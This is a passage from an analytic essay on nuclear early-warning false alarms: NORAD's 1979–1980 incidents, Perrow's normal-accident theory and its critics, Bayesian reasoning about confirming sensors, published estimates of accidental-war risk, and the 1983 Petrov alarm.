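One often repeated story makes the danger sound much more immediate. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report some 250 incoming missiles. The aide called again and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 collection dates this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of the calls. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so his account is weaker evidence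 than the memoranda written at the time.

Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In reply, the US government called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had a point, writing that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. A US defense official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

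## What is tight coupling, and do warning systems have it?

In June 1980, a failed circuit in Colorado led to a command aircraft taking off from Hawaii, although NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow began work on a theory of how small faults can have such distant effects. He published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

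Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that one step forces the next before anyone can intervene. Complexity makes a fault hard to understand, and tight coupling lets it spread while operators are still trying to understand it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, although they may be very rare.

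Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. A university course's review of *Normal Accidents* describes how the pumps that carried heat away from the reactor stopped, and two emergency pumps started. But maintenance workers had left the emergency valves closed, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened and stuck. Its light showed only that the control room had signalled it to close, so the operators believed it had closed. All this happened within 13 seconds, and the valve stayed open for 140 minutes. The operators could have handled any one of these failures easily, but together the failures melted about half the reactor core.

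### The marks of each property

Perrow placed many kinds of system on a chart by complexity and coupling. The table gives one or two examples from each corner.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Post offices | Universities |

A dam is linear because its failures follow a sequence that people can understand, but it is tightly coupled because nobody can pause the water once it starts to escape. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Perrow thought people should abandon, shrink or redesign some systems that were complex, tightly coupled and capable of catastrophe.

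Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists the characteristics of each property. The next table applies those of tight coupling to nuclear warning and response.

| Mark of tight coupling | Where it fits | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No room for delay | Silo missiles must leave before enemy warheads land, and bombers have minutes to escape. | Submarines at sea can wait, and a president can ride out the attack. |
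| Fixed order of steps | In 1980, Pacific Command had to ready its command aircraft whenever a threat assessment conference began. | Officials in a conference can skip steps or return to earlier ones. |
| One route to the goal | Only the president can order a US nuclear launch. | Officers can check a report by satellite, radar or telephone. |
| Little slack | In Blair's timeline, the steps before and after the decision use up most of the flight time. | Officers held more than 1,600 conferences to evaluate data in 1979, and only two events that year led to a threat assessment conference. |
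| Only built-in substitutes | If data lines fail, sensor crews read their reports aloud in a set format. | In June 1980, officers noticed that the false counts differed between command posts, a clue that nobody had planned. |

The conferences are the loosest part of the system because they give people time to doubt a report. The tightest parts are the protective steps that planners fixed in advance to save time. Bracken, a Yale political scientist, wrote in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* in the late 1980s that US missile and submarine bases automatically went to a higher level of alert in November 1979.

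Perrow's list leaves out whether people can reverse a step, which matters a great deal here. SAC's crews started their engines within two minutes of the false display in June 1980, so that step was tightly coupled to the warning. But the crews could shut the engines down, whereas nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

Perrow's signs of complexity include unrelated parts placed close together, single parts that serve several others, feedback loops, indirect information and limited understanding. The warning system had most of these in 1979 and 1980. NORAD ran test software on its live warning computers, one minicomputer served several command posts, and staff could not see that machine's output or explain the 1979 alarm. But the direct feeds from the satellites and coastal radars had few connections to the rest of the system, so officers could use them to check the faulty messages.

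### Who should have the authority to act?

Perrow argued that tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of control. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. If the system is also complex, it needs local control as well, because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once. He found that risky systems were usually too centralised, and he saw no clear solution short of an expensive redesign.

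The rules adopted after June 1980 illustrate the problem. SAC could now alert the bombers only if NORAD had confidence in a warning or SAC had direct sensor data of its own. This gave more control to the centre, where the false messages had come from. SAC could still use some local judgment because of its direct sensor data, so the choice between central and local control was not as stark as Perrow suggested.

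### Sagan's test of the theory

Researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts were more optimistic than Perrow. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions that are important in this theory, including leaders who put safety first, backup channels, local authority to respond quickly, constant training, and learning from accidents.

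Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the US nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). His cases included the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule, Greenland. He also used later events, such as the 1973 nuclear alert, to see whether the military had learned from earlier mistakes. If high-reliability theory was right, backups should have caught errors and the same kinds of mistake should have become less common. If Perrow was right, the backups themselves should have been involved in some failures, and learning should have been patchy.

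Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He added that organisations learn badly because people have limited attention and information, and because groups within an organisation protect their own interests. According to Perrow's summary, Sagan found that training was ineffective, that people often failed to learn from accidents, and that the lessons they did draw could make matters worse.

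NORAD's record partly supports each side. Its staff kept testing on the live system after the 1979 alarm and caused another in June 1980, but the separate test facility opened that September.

### The Duluth alarm

One of Sagan's cases began at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* recounts that a guard saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm alerted other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the signal for nuclear war instead.

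The intruder at Duluth was a black bear, but pilots at Volk Field boarded fighters armed with nuclear weapons. According to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, a commander who realised the mistake had to drive onto the runway to stop the aircraft from taking off.

In Perrow's terms, two minor faults interacted. Mistaking a bear for a saboteur would alone have caused only a security search, and the wiring mistake would have had no effect until someone used the alarm. After the signal, the pilots followed a fixed sequence to their aircraft. The remaining slack was the time they needed to reach the runway, and in that time someone used a car to stop them.

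Both theories can explain the officer who drove out to block the runway. Perrow's supporters can say that the base was lucky, because no procedure provided for this. High-reliability researchers expect people on the spot to improvise when the rules fail, as the officer did.

These fighters carried air-to-air weapons, so a mistaken take-off would not have been an attack on the Soviet Union. But each had only one pilot, and Racket quotes Sagan as saying that there was only the pilot's determination and training to prevent the weapon's use. Craig, in *Testing Organisation Man*, reads Sagan's book as showing that accidents almost caused a nuclear exchange in the missile crisis. The Duluth alarm alone does not show that, because several more things would have had to go wrong.

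### How a backup can add failures

The alarm link between the bases was a safety measure, and it carried the error from Duluth to Volk Field. This is one reason Perrow and Sagan distrusted redundancy, or having more than one part or person able to do the same job. An extra part can fail in its own way. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of a Michigan reactor whose core partly melted in 1966 after a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. At NORAD in 1980, messages sent to check that the lines were working carried the false attack warnings.

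Backup channels may also need more equipment to manage them. Hayes quotes the 2011 Strategic Command instruction on sensor reports that travel by two paths, a fast one for everyday use and a slower one meant to survive an attack. Software has to identify and delete the second copy of each report. If it failed, it could count one missile twice or delete a genuine report.

Redundancy can also make people overconfident. The booster rockets of the space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals at each joint. The managers who approved its last launch, in cold weather, relied partly on the second seal in case the first failed. The first seal's failure led to the second's, and the shuttle was destroyed. Similarly, two missile sensors are less useful than they appear if one fault can cause errors in both.

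These examples do not prove that backups do more harm than good. Officers identified the 1979 and 1980 alarms as false by checking separate sensor data, a form of redundancy. That data helped because it did not pass through the part that had failed.

### One side's precaution is the other side's indication

So far the system has been one country's warning network. Bracken argued that US and Soviet forces had in some respects combined into "a single gigantic nuclear system". Each country watched the other for signs of attack and took precautions when it saw any. Those precautions could then look like preparations for attack to the other side. An article from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how a false alarm could start such a sequence. With details added for illustration, one round goes as follows:

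1. Country A's computers show a false attack. While its officers check the report, bomber crews start their engines.
2. Country B's satellites or listening posts detect the activity. They can't detect the computer fault that caused it, so B has a true report of an unexplained alert.
3. B disperses its own bombers and sends submarines out of port to protect them.
4. A's sensors detect B's movements, which seem to confirm the original report.
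5. A raises its alert again, and B now has more reason for concern.

At step 4, A's officers have two reports of danger, and the second is accurate. But B moved only because A did, so the second report isn't independent evidence of an attack.

Whether the alerts die out depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose one side raises its readiness by 10 invented units, and each response is half as large as the one before. The increases are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each response is instead 20 percent larger than the one before, the increases are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they keep growing until one side stops responding. Tight coupling makes each round faster, and it also makes a strong response more likely if planners have fixed the steps in advance.

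Bracken describes an exchange in April 1978 that subsided. Two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the US east coast, where they could have hit bomber bases or Washington with very little warning. The US Navy tracked them with underwater microphones. Strategic Air Command then raised the alert at several bomber bases and eventually moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show the Soviet Union that the Americans had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions.

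Coupling between adversaries can therefore calm a situation as well as make it worse, although Bracken writes "apparently", so the reason the submarines moved is uncertain. The limited response probably helped, because Soviet observers could see that only the bombers were active and that US submarines in port stayed there. In a crisis, with many forces moving, it would be harder to tell a precaution from preparations to attack.

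A crisis can also make unrelated events look connected. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, US officials received reports that unidentified jets were flying over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters were over Syria, a British bomber had been shot down, and a Soviet fleet was leaving the Black Sea. According to Bracken, the jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a planned exercise. A White House general reportedly feared that the reports could set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

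Bracken thought the many checks in the system made a war from a single failure, such as a bad chip, less likely than it had been 25 years earlier. He was concerned about several events happening close together while forces were on alert, because going on alert means removing some of the checks. Bruce Blair identifies a further danger in his work on launch on warning. If both countries might launch before warheads land, neither has much time to find out whether the other is only reacting.

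The coupling may now involve more than two sides. Bracken (2019), in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, counts at least 18 countries whose command systems matter, including nine with nuclear weapons. A Chinese alert meant for India, for example, could also worry the United States, and a US response could worry Russia.

### Can the theory be tested?

Perrow's critics complain that no evidence could prove him wrong. If a system has run safely for decades, he can say that its normal accident has not happened yet. The article *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* calls this assumption one of the theory's two main problems.

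Researchers can check some of the theory's claims, such as that complex and tightly coupled plants should have more system accidents than simpler ones. Perrow cites a 1999 study in which Wolf and Berniker measured both properties in the petroleum industry and found support for his theory. He also accepted some evidence against his expectations. When computer clocks reached the year 2000, many small systems failed but the failures did not spread, and he concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". He suggested that a single hard-wired system can be tightly coupled inside but only loosely connected to others.

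Measurement is a more serious difficulty. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues object that Perrow defined his terms vaguely and gave whole industries a single position on his chart. They point out that commercial aviation has a very good safety record even though Perrow put it in the dangerous corner, while mining has a bad record despite a safer position. They also quote Perrow's admission that he may have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents. If he did, using the chart to predict accidents would be circular.

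Perrow argued that a catastrophe needs several conditions at once, which is why dangerous systems can go a long time without one. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984 because a large amount of poison escaped near crowded homes whose residents had no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had similar potential but lacked the other conditions. Because catastrophes depend on these other conditions too, Perrow's theory is harder to test by counting them.

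Leveson and colleagues suggest measuring the features of a particular design. Engineers distinguish several types of coupling, including time, control and data coupling. All three were present in June 1980:

- **Data:** One faulty minicomputer could change the displays at several command posts.
- **Control:** The start of a conference obliged Pacific Command to ready an aircraft.
- **Time:** The bombers would have had only minutes to escape a real attack.

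Separating these types of coupling is more useful than calling the whole system tightly coupled, because people can change one type without changing the others. A new message format and better checks on outgoing data dealt with the first type. A different rule at Pacific Command could have dealt with the second. The third depends on how quickly missiles arrive and on what a country wants to do before they land.

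### Can engineers design these accidents out?

Leveson and her colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling increase risk. They reject his view that accidents must follow, because designers can choose how much of each to build in. They consider backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. It is usually better to remove a hazard, simplify the design or separate parts that don't need to affect one another.

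Dulac and colleagues use air traffic control as their main example. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how one sector can affect another, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues argue that the system was safe because its designers had made it loosely coupled. They also use this point against the high-reliability researchers, who had seen air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled organisation that worked safely.

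Perrow also cited air traffic control as a system that became looser over time, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They disagree about how far a dangerous system can change and still do its job. Leveson and colleagues accept that looser designs are often less efficient. In nuclear warning, efficiency includes being able to act before warheads land. NORAD could stop sending messages that looked like empty attack warnings without reducing that ability. But a country that insists on launching its silo missiles under attack can't add much time for checking.

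The best evidence for optimism is that no false alarm has ever caused a nuclear launch. Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's near misses could be evidence of either luck or effective safeguards. The clean record rules out a very high risk, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate one. With a 1 percent chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of getting through 65 years without one would be about 52 percent. Even at 4.5 percent a year, it would be about 5 percent. These figures assume that the risk is constant and that each year is independent, neither of which is likely. A large nuclear war might also have left nobody to study the record, so anyone able to study it will tend to find that no such war has happened.

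### Have regional commands become more tightly linked?

Hayes argues that the US system has become more tightly coupled since the Cold War. In the 1980s, he writes, some experts compared nuclear command to the Olympic rings, because regional commands were connected, but loosely enough that a mistake in one would weaken before it reached the others. He thinks a regional event could now spread within seconds or minutes through a centralised global system, which could make the event worse.

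The 2011 instruction gives him some support. The same infrared satellites and control station in Colorado served both theatre and strategic warning, so one fault could affect both. Theatre ground stations could also send warnings directly into the data links of forces in the region.

But the instruction describes the theatre system as separate from the strategic one, although the two share components. The instruction also includes barriers to the spread of errors. Staff at the Missile Warning Center had to work out whether a theatre report was real, and a faulty theatre station could shut off its own outgoing messages. Hayes gives no example of a theatre error that spread into strategic warning.

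Hayes's account of the 1980s is also doubtful. Bracken wrote at the time that the shift from loose to tight coupling was the greatest change in nuclear forces in 25 years. In June 1980, a regional command's aircraft took off from Hawaii because of a fault in Colorado. The rings were not coupled loosely enough to stop that error, although it travelled from the centre to the region and Hayes is mainly worried about errors travelling the other way.

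The 2011 instruction can't establish how tightly the commands are linked in 2026, and on its own it can't show a change over time. Hayes acknowledges that newer rules may have replaced it and that no current conference figures are public. He also cites a redacted June 2004 Strategic Command directive on the theatre system. Comparing the two documents could show whether the links grew tighter between 2004 and 2011, but not whether they were loose in the 1980s.

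## How much can a second sensor settle?

Officers identified the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking them against a second source. How much such a check can prove depends partly on the sensors, but also on how likely an attack was before anyone looked at them. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of attack after a report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds of an attack before the report express the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the report if there is an attack, divided by the chance of getting it if there is none. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1995) applies this reasoning to US nuclear warning. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck treat probability as a degree of belief, so they can assign a probability to an event that has never happened.

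### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Each of two sensors detects 99 percent of attacks and falsely reports a raid on 0.1 percent of days, or about once every three years. The likelihood ratio of a report from either sensor is 0.99 divided by 0.001, which is 990.

One report therefore raises the odds of an attack to 990 in a million, a probability of about 0.1 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. A billion such days would include about 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would report 990 of them. It would also produce about a million false reports, so only about one report in a thousand would be true.

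If the second sensor also reports a raid, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 990, which brings the probability to about 50 percent. The probability is no higher, even though two very good sensors agree, because attacks are so rare.

If the second sensor should have detected the attack but reports nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.999, or about 0.01, and the probability of an attack falls from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent. But if the missiles would still be below a radar's horizon, the radar will report nothing whether or not there is an attack, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.1 percent. An officer who hears "no radar contact" therefore needs to know whether the radar could have detected the missiles yet.

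### One fault, two reports

Now suppose the sensors share a weakness, so that when the first gives a false report, the second has a 10 percent chance of giving one too. This is called a common-cause failure. The second report's likelihood ratio drops from 990 to 9.9, and the two reports together give a probability of only about 1 percent.

A shared weakness of this sort matters little when the second sensor contradicts the first. The second sensor still stays silent in 90 percent of false alarms, so its silence remains strong evidence against an attack. Silence would be much weaker evidence if the sensors shared a different weakness, such as a type of jamming that blinded both.

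In a 1987 analysis, Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defense secretary, judged it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false reports on the same day unless they shared a way of failing (summarised in slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018). Sensors that rely on different physics avoid some shared causes of failure, but they don't protect against a fault in the computers that combine their data. On 3 June 1980, one bad circuit made the same display falsely show both submarine missiles and ICBMs, so an officer could have mistaken a single fault for two separate confirmations.

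Marsh wrote that a large launch is easier to judge than a single missile, because it strongly indicates a real attack. This reasoning helps rule out natural phenomena, which rarely resemble hundreds of missiles, but not software errors. Software can display a large false attack as easily as a small one, and it displayed a massive one in November 1979.

### The same reports in a crisis

Suppose a crisis raises the probability of an attack on a given day to 1 percent. The sensors are as accurate as before, but their reports now lead to very different conclusions.

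| Evidence | Ordinary day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.0001% | 1% |
| One report | 0.1% | 91% |
| Two independent reports | 50% | 99.99% |
| Two reports, with the shared weakness | 1% | 99% |
| One report, and silence from a sensor that should have seen the attack | 0.001% | 9% |
| One report, and silence from a sensor that could not yet see it | 0.1% | 91% |

On an ordinary day, a clear contradiction from the second sensor nearly settles whether the attack is real. On the crisis day, it still leaves about one chance in eleven that the attack is real, so reviewers have good reason to look for a third source. If another independent sensor of the same quality detected nothing, the probability would fall to 0.1 percent.

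Nearly everything in the right-hand column follows from the 1 percent starting probability, which is a judgment, not a measurement. It must also refer to the right period. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an attack at some point in a 30-day crisis, which is about 0.35 percent for any one day. If the officer starts from the daily figure, one report and one clean contradiction leave a probability of about 3 percent. Mistakenly starting from 10 percent would give 52 percent from the same evidence.

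Another mistake is to count the crisis itself as a sighting. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair as saying that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence, so international tension and a single false alarm could have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way. Tension is relevant, and in the table it shifts the odds more than a sensor report does. But intelligence that an enemy is preparing for war may stay true for weeks, so it can't confirm that missiles are in the air at a particular minute.

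Blair also found that in a crisis NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. The weight such a loss deserves depends on how often the sensor fails for other reasons. A crisis can also make false reports more common, for example if operators lower a cut-off to avoid missing anything. If false reports became ten times as frequent, the probability of an attack after one report on the crisis day would be 50 percent instead of 91.

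### When is the probability high enough to act?

The answer depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let F be the harm from acting when there is no attack, and M the harm from failing to act when there is one. Acting does less expected harm when the probability of attack, p, is above a threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

Starting bomber engines by mistake does little harm, while leaving the bombers on the ground in a real attack could destroy them. If M is 10,000 times F, the threshold is about 0.01 percent. A single report on an ordinary day puts the probability of attack above that, so SAC could reasonably start engines on a warning its officers already doubted.

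A mistaken missile launch would start a nuclear war. Suppose a president considers this 999 times as bad as losing the silo missiles in a real attack, since the submarines could still retaliate. By that weighting, launching would be justified only if the probability of a real attack were above 99.9 percent. On the crisis day, neither one report nor two reports with a shared weakness would raise the probability that high.

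Suppose advisers convince the president that the attack will also destroy the command system, leaving no way to retaliate. If the president considers that as bad as a mistaken launch, the threshold falls to 50 percent, and a single report on the crisis day is enough to meet it, even though the evidence about the attack hasn't changed.

The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* recounts the view that nobody could be sure command would survive an attack, and that retaliation afterward would be much less effective anyway. According to the James Martin Center's slides, however, Carter concluded that enough of the US command system would survive to assure massive retaliation, even if it came late. A president who believes Carter can demand much stronger evidence before launching. The reliability of the warning also matters, and *Warning Systems and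 Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) includes it among the factors in choosing between four policies for responding to an attack.

### Deadlines that come before the second report

The threshold applies to a choice between acting now and never acting, but a president may also be able to wait. On the crisis day, launching on one report carries a 9 percent chance of starting a war by mistake. Waiting for the second sensor would expose nearly all false alarms, because that sensor reports no attack in 99.9 percent of them. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, study a similar choice for an intelligence analyst, who can warn of an attack immediately or wait to learn more.

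Waiting for a second report is only possible if it arrives in time. Marsh estimated that a second kind of sensor would detect a missile between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after its launch. For ICBMs, this left at least 17.5 minutes before the last moment to order a launch in response. For a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, that moment came nine minutes after the missile's launch, so the second report, from radar, might arrive half a minute too late.

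Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reached a similar conclusion in *Accidental Nuclear War*. The table gives their best guesses of how many minutes are available for an informed decision, as Barrett and colleagues reproduced them.

| Apparent attack | Waiting for satellites and radar | Acting on either alone |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs aimed at the United States | 15.25 | 20.25 |
| Submarine missiles aimed at the United States | 0 | 3.25 |
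| ICBMs aimed at the Soviet Union | 11 | 16 |
| Submarine missiles aimed at the Soviet Union | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for the second sensor uses up five minutes of the decision time in an ICBM attack, and all of it in a submarine attack on the United States. In the submarine case, the president must either act on one sensor or give up the option of launching before impact. Giving up that option is still the better choice if the evidence is below the threshold.

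These authors use two terms more strictly than US officials do. In their models, launch on warning requires an indication from only one kind of sensor, while launch under attack requires indications from both kinds.

### Marsh's estimate: one year or 19,467

Marsh asked how often false alarms alone could lead to a US launch in peacetime. She counted six threat assessment conferences in what she took to be six years and so assumed one serious false alarm a year, although her table covers seven years. If the president always launched on a single unconfirmed detection, the average wait for an accidental war would be one year. She called this a lower bound because a false alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president.

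A mistaken launch under attack requires two overlapping false alarms. Marsh allowed three minutes to carry out a launch, so in a 30-minute ICBM attack the second alarm had to begin within 27 minutes of the first. If one alarm a year arrives at random, the chance of an overlap is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.005 percent. The average wait for an overlap is then 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, with a nine-minute limit, it is 58,400 years.

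Some of Marsh's simplifications exaggerate the danger. She let any two alarms count, even from the same kind of sensor, and didn't require them to agree on where the missiles came from or where they would land. But the 19,467-year wait assumes that alarms are independent, and NORAD's were not. The alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 had the same cause. If one false alarm in a hundred brought a matching alarm from the other kind of sensor, the wait would fall to about 100 years. Marsh herself wrote that the system's complexity protected only against isolated failures.

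### Wallace, Crissey and Sennott: alarms that outlast the clock

Wallace and colleagues modelled a crisis in which both superpowers had adopted launch on warning. They treated a false alarm as dangerous if people couldn't resolve it before the time to decide ran out. They concluded that a lengthy crisis had about a 50 percent chance of producing an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

They assumed that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly but a few drag on. If the average is y minutes, the chance that an alarm lasts longer than w minutes is e^(−w/y). A rough calculation with similar inputs uses the 1983 figure of 255 conferences on possible threats a year, or about 21 in a 30-day crisis. If each takes an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, the chance that at least one outlasts a 10-minute deadline is about 70 percent.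 With a 20-minute deadline, it is about 7 percent.

The result is just as sensitive to the average. If officers needed two minutes on average instead of 3.5, the 70 percent would fall to about 13 percent. The result also depends on the assumed exponential shape, because the few longest alarms determine it. Barrett and colleagues noted that this assumption still needed checking against data.

The weakest step is to treat an unresolved conference as a trigger for war. Wallace told Peace Magazine in 1986 that NORAD had hundreds of false alarms a year but, on average, only one that was extremely serious. At that rate, the chance of a serious alarm in a 30-day crisis is about 8 percent. A figure of 50 percent requires counting ordinary evaluations that run late. Marsh had objected to this in an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, because NORAD didn't regard such conferences as false alarms and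 no rule made retaliation automatic when time ran out. Wallace answered that in a crisis one unsubstantiated warning could be enough if leaders already had some reason to expect an attack.

### Barrett, Baum and Hostetler: a yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues extended this work to estimate the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false warning. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must all happen for a disaster to occur. In theirs, a false alarm must arise and reach the national leader, and the leader must order a launch. They ran 10,000 simulations, each time drawing the inputs from a range of plausible values.

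| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis each year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Conferences on possible threats each year | 43 to 255 | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences each year | 0 or 2 | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Average time to resolve a possible threat | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
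| Chance that a leader launches on a false warning in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No known case |

In the main version, where leaders might believe a false warning even in calm times, the median risk was 0.9 percent a year and the mean 2 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. In the other version, where leaders would launch only during a crisis, the median was 0.3 percent and the range was 0.001 to 5 percent. These figures come from the June 2013 preprint, which carries a warning that the published article differs significantly.

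If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would allow more time for decisions, the median in the main version fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent.

The assumption about leaders is the hardest to defend. For calm periods, the only relevant case was in 1995, when Russia's president considered a false warning set off by a Norwegian research rocket and did not launch. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updated on this one case, which gave an average launch probability of one in three. Few people would expect a president to launch after one in three false warnings in peacetime. If the probability were one in a hundred, the calm-period risk would be about 33 times smaller. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious here.

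Oddly, the same method makes a system with a third as many false alarms as another look almost as dangerous, because there is less evidence that people can handle its alarms. If n threat assessment conferences have all ended without reaching the president, the estimated chance that the next one will reach him averages 1/(n + 2). This is about 3 percent after 30 harmless conferences and about 8 percent after 10.

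Barrett and colleagues also assumed that Russia's warning system works like the American one and that alarm rates had not changed much in 30 years. They thought their crisis estimate was probably too high, but that their total could be too low because they had left out many ways of failing. By their calculation, 37 years without an accidental war are enough to reject only an average risk above 8 percent a year.

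### Other and later estimates

Barrett and colleagues compared their result with Martin Hellman's estimate of the risk of deterrence failing from all causes, which was around 1 percent a year. The two figures are close, but they aren't independent, since Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. Hellman's estimate was also broader because it included deliberate attacks.

In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman still thought that a full assessment of this kind needed significant further research. In *What Are the Odds* (2013), Lundgren used Bayesian statistics, arguing that classical methods are "woefully inadequate" when data are so limited. Barrett's RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, broadened the problem to include a country mistaking an exercise or a malfunction for a provocation as well as for an attack. Better data would help more than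 another method, but as of 2013, NORAD had released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

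## What happens when the second check is ambiguous?

In June 1980, the direct sensor feeds plainly contradicted NORAD's false missile counts. Officers reviewing other alarms have had only an ambiguous cross-check, meaning that the second source was late, blind or partial, fitted only some of the facts, or might have shared a fault with the first. The known cases fall into four kinds:

- The second sensor can't detect the attack yet, as when Soviet satellites reported five US missiles in 1983.
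- A real object fits part of the pattern of an attack. Examples are a falling rocket body in 1979, a Soviet training launch in 1980 and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.
- Two sources seem to agree because of a shared fault or a coincidence. In 1962, a satellite rose over a US radar while its crew was running a test tape.
- The missile is real but its purpose is unclear, as when India accidentally fired one into Pakistan in 2022.

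### Before the radars could report: September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a satellite control centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch in the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. Further reports brought the total to five missiles, and the computers raised the warning to "missile attack".

Petrov could not yet check the satellite alert against the radars around the edge of the Soviet Union. These radars gave leaders about 15 minutes' warning, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The Soviet Union had added the satellites that year to extend the warning to about 30 minutes, so for roughly the first 15 minutes of an alert, the radars would show no missiles even if the attack was real.

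Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. The satellite picture did not confirm a launch, but it was only a partial check because it came from the same sensor as the alarm. It could expose a software mistake but could not prove that the satellite was working properly. Petrov told the command post above him that the alarm was false. According to the website Russia Matters, he had about ten minutes to make that judgment.

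According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Forden and his co-authors offer a likely reconstruction. The satellite viewed the US missile fields at a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But that night, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line. High clouds over the base may have reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and the count rose as one cloud after another caught the light.

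The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic to view the same missile fields from a different angle. Both satellites detect heat, so they do not provide dual phenomenology. But sunlight is unlikely to dazzle both at once, and the second satellite can detect a launch long before a radar can.

### Could Petrov's report alone have led to a launch?

According to Kimball, Petrov later said he had refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, believes the alarm automatically went up the military chain of command to the General Staff at the top. If so, Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors, but he could tell them he thought it was false.

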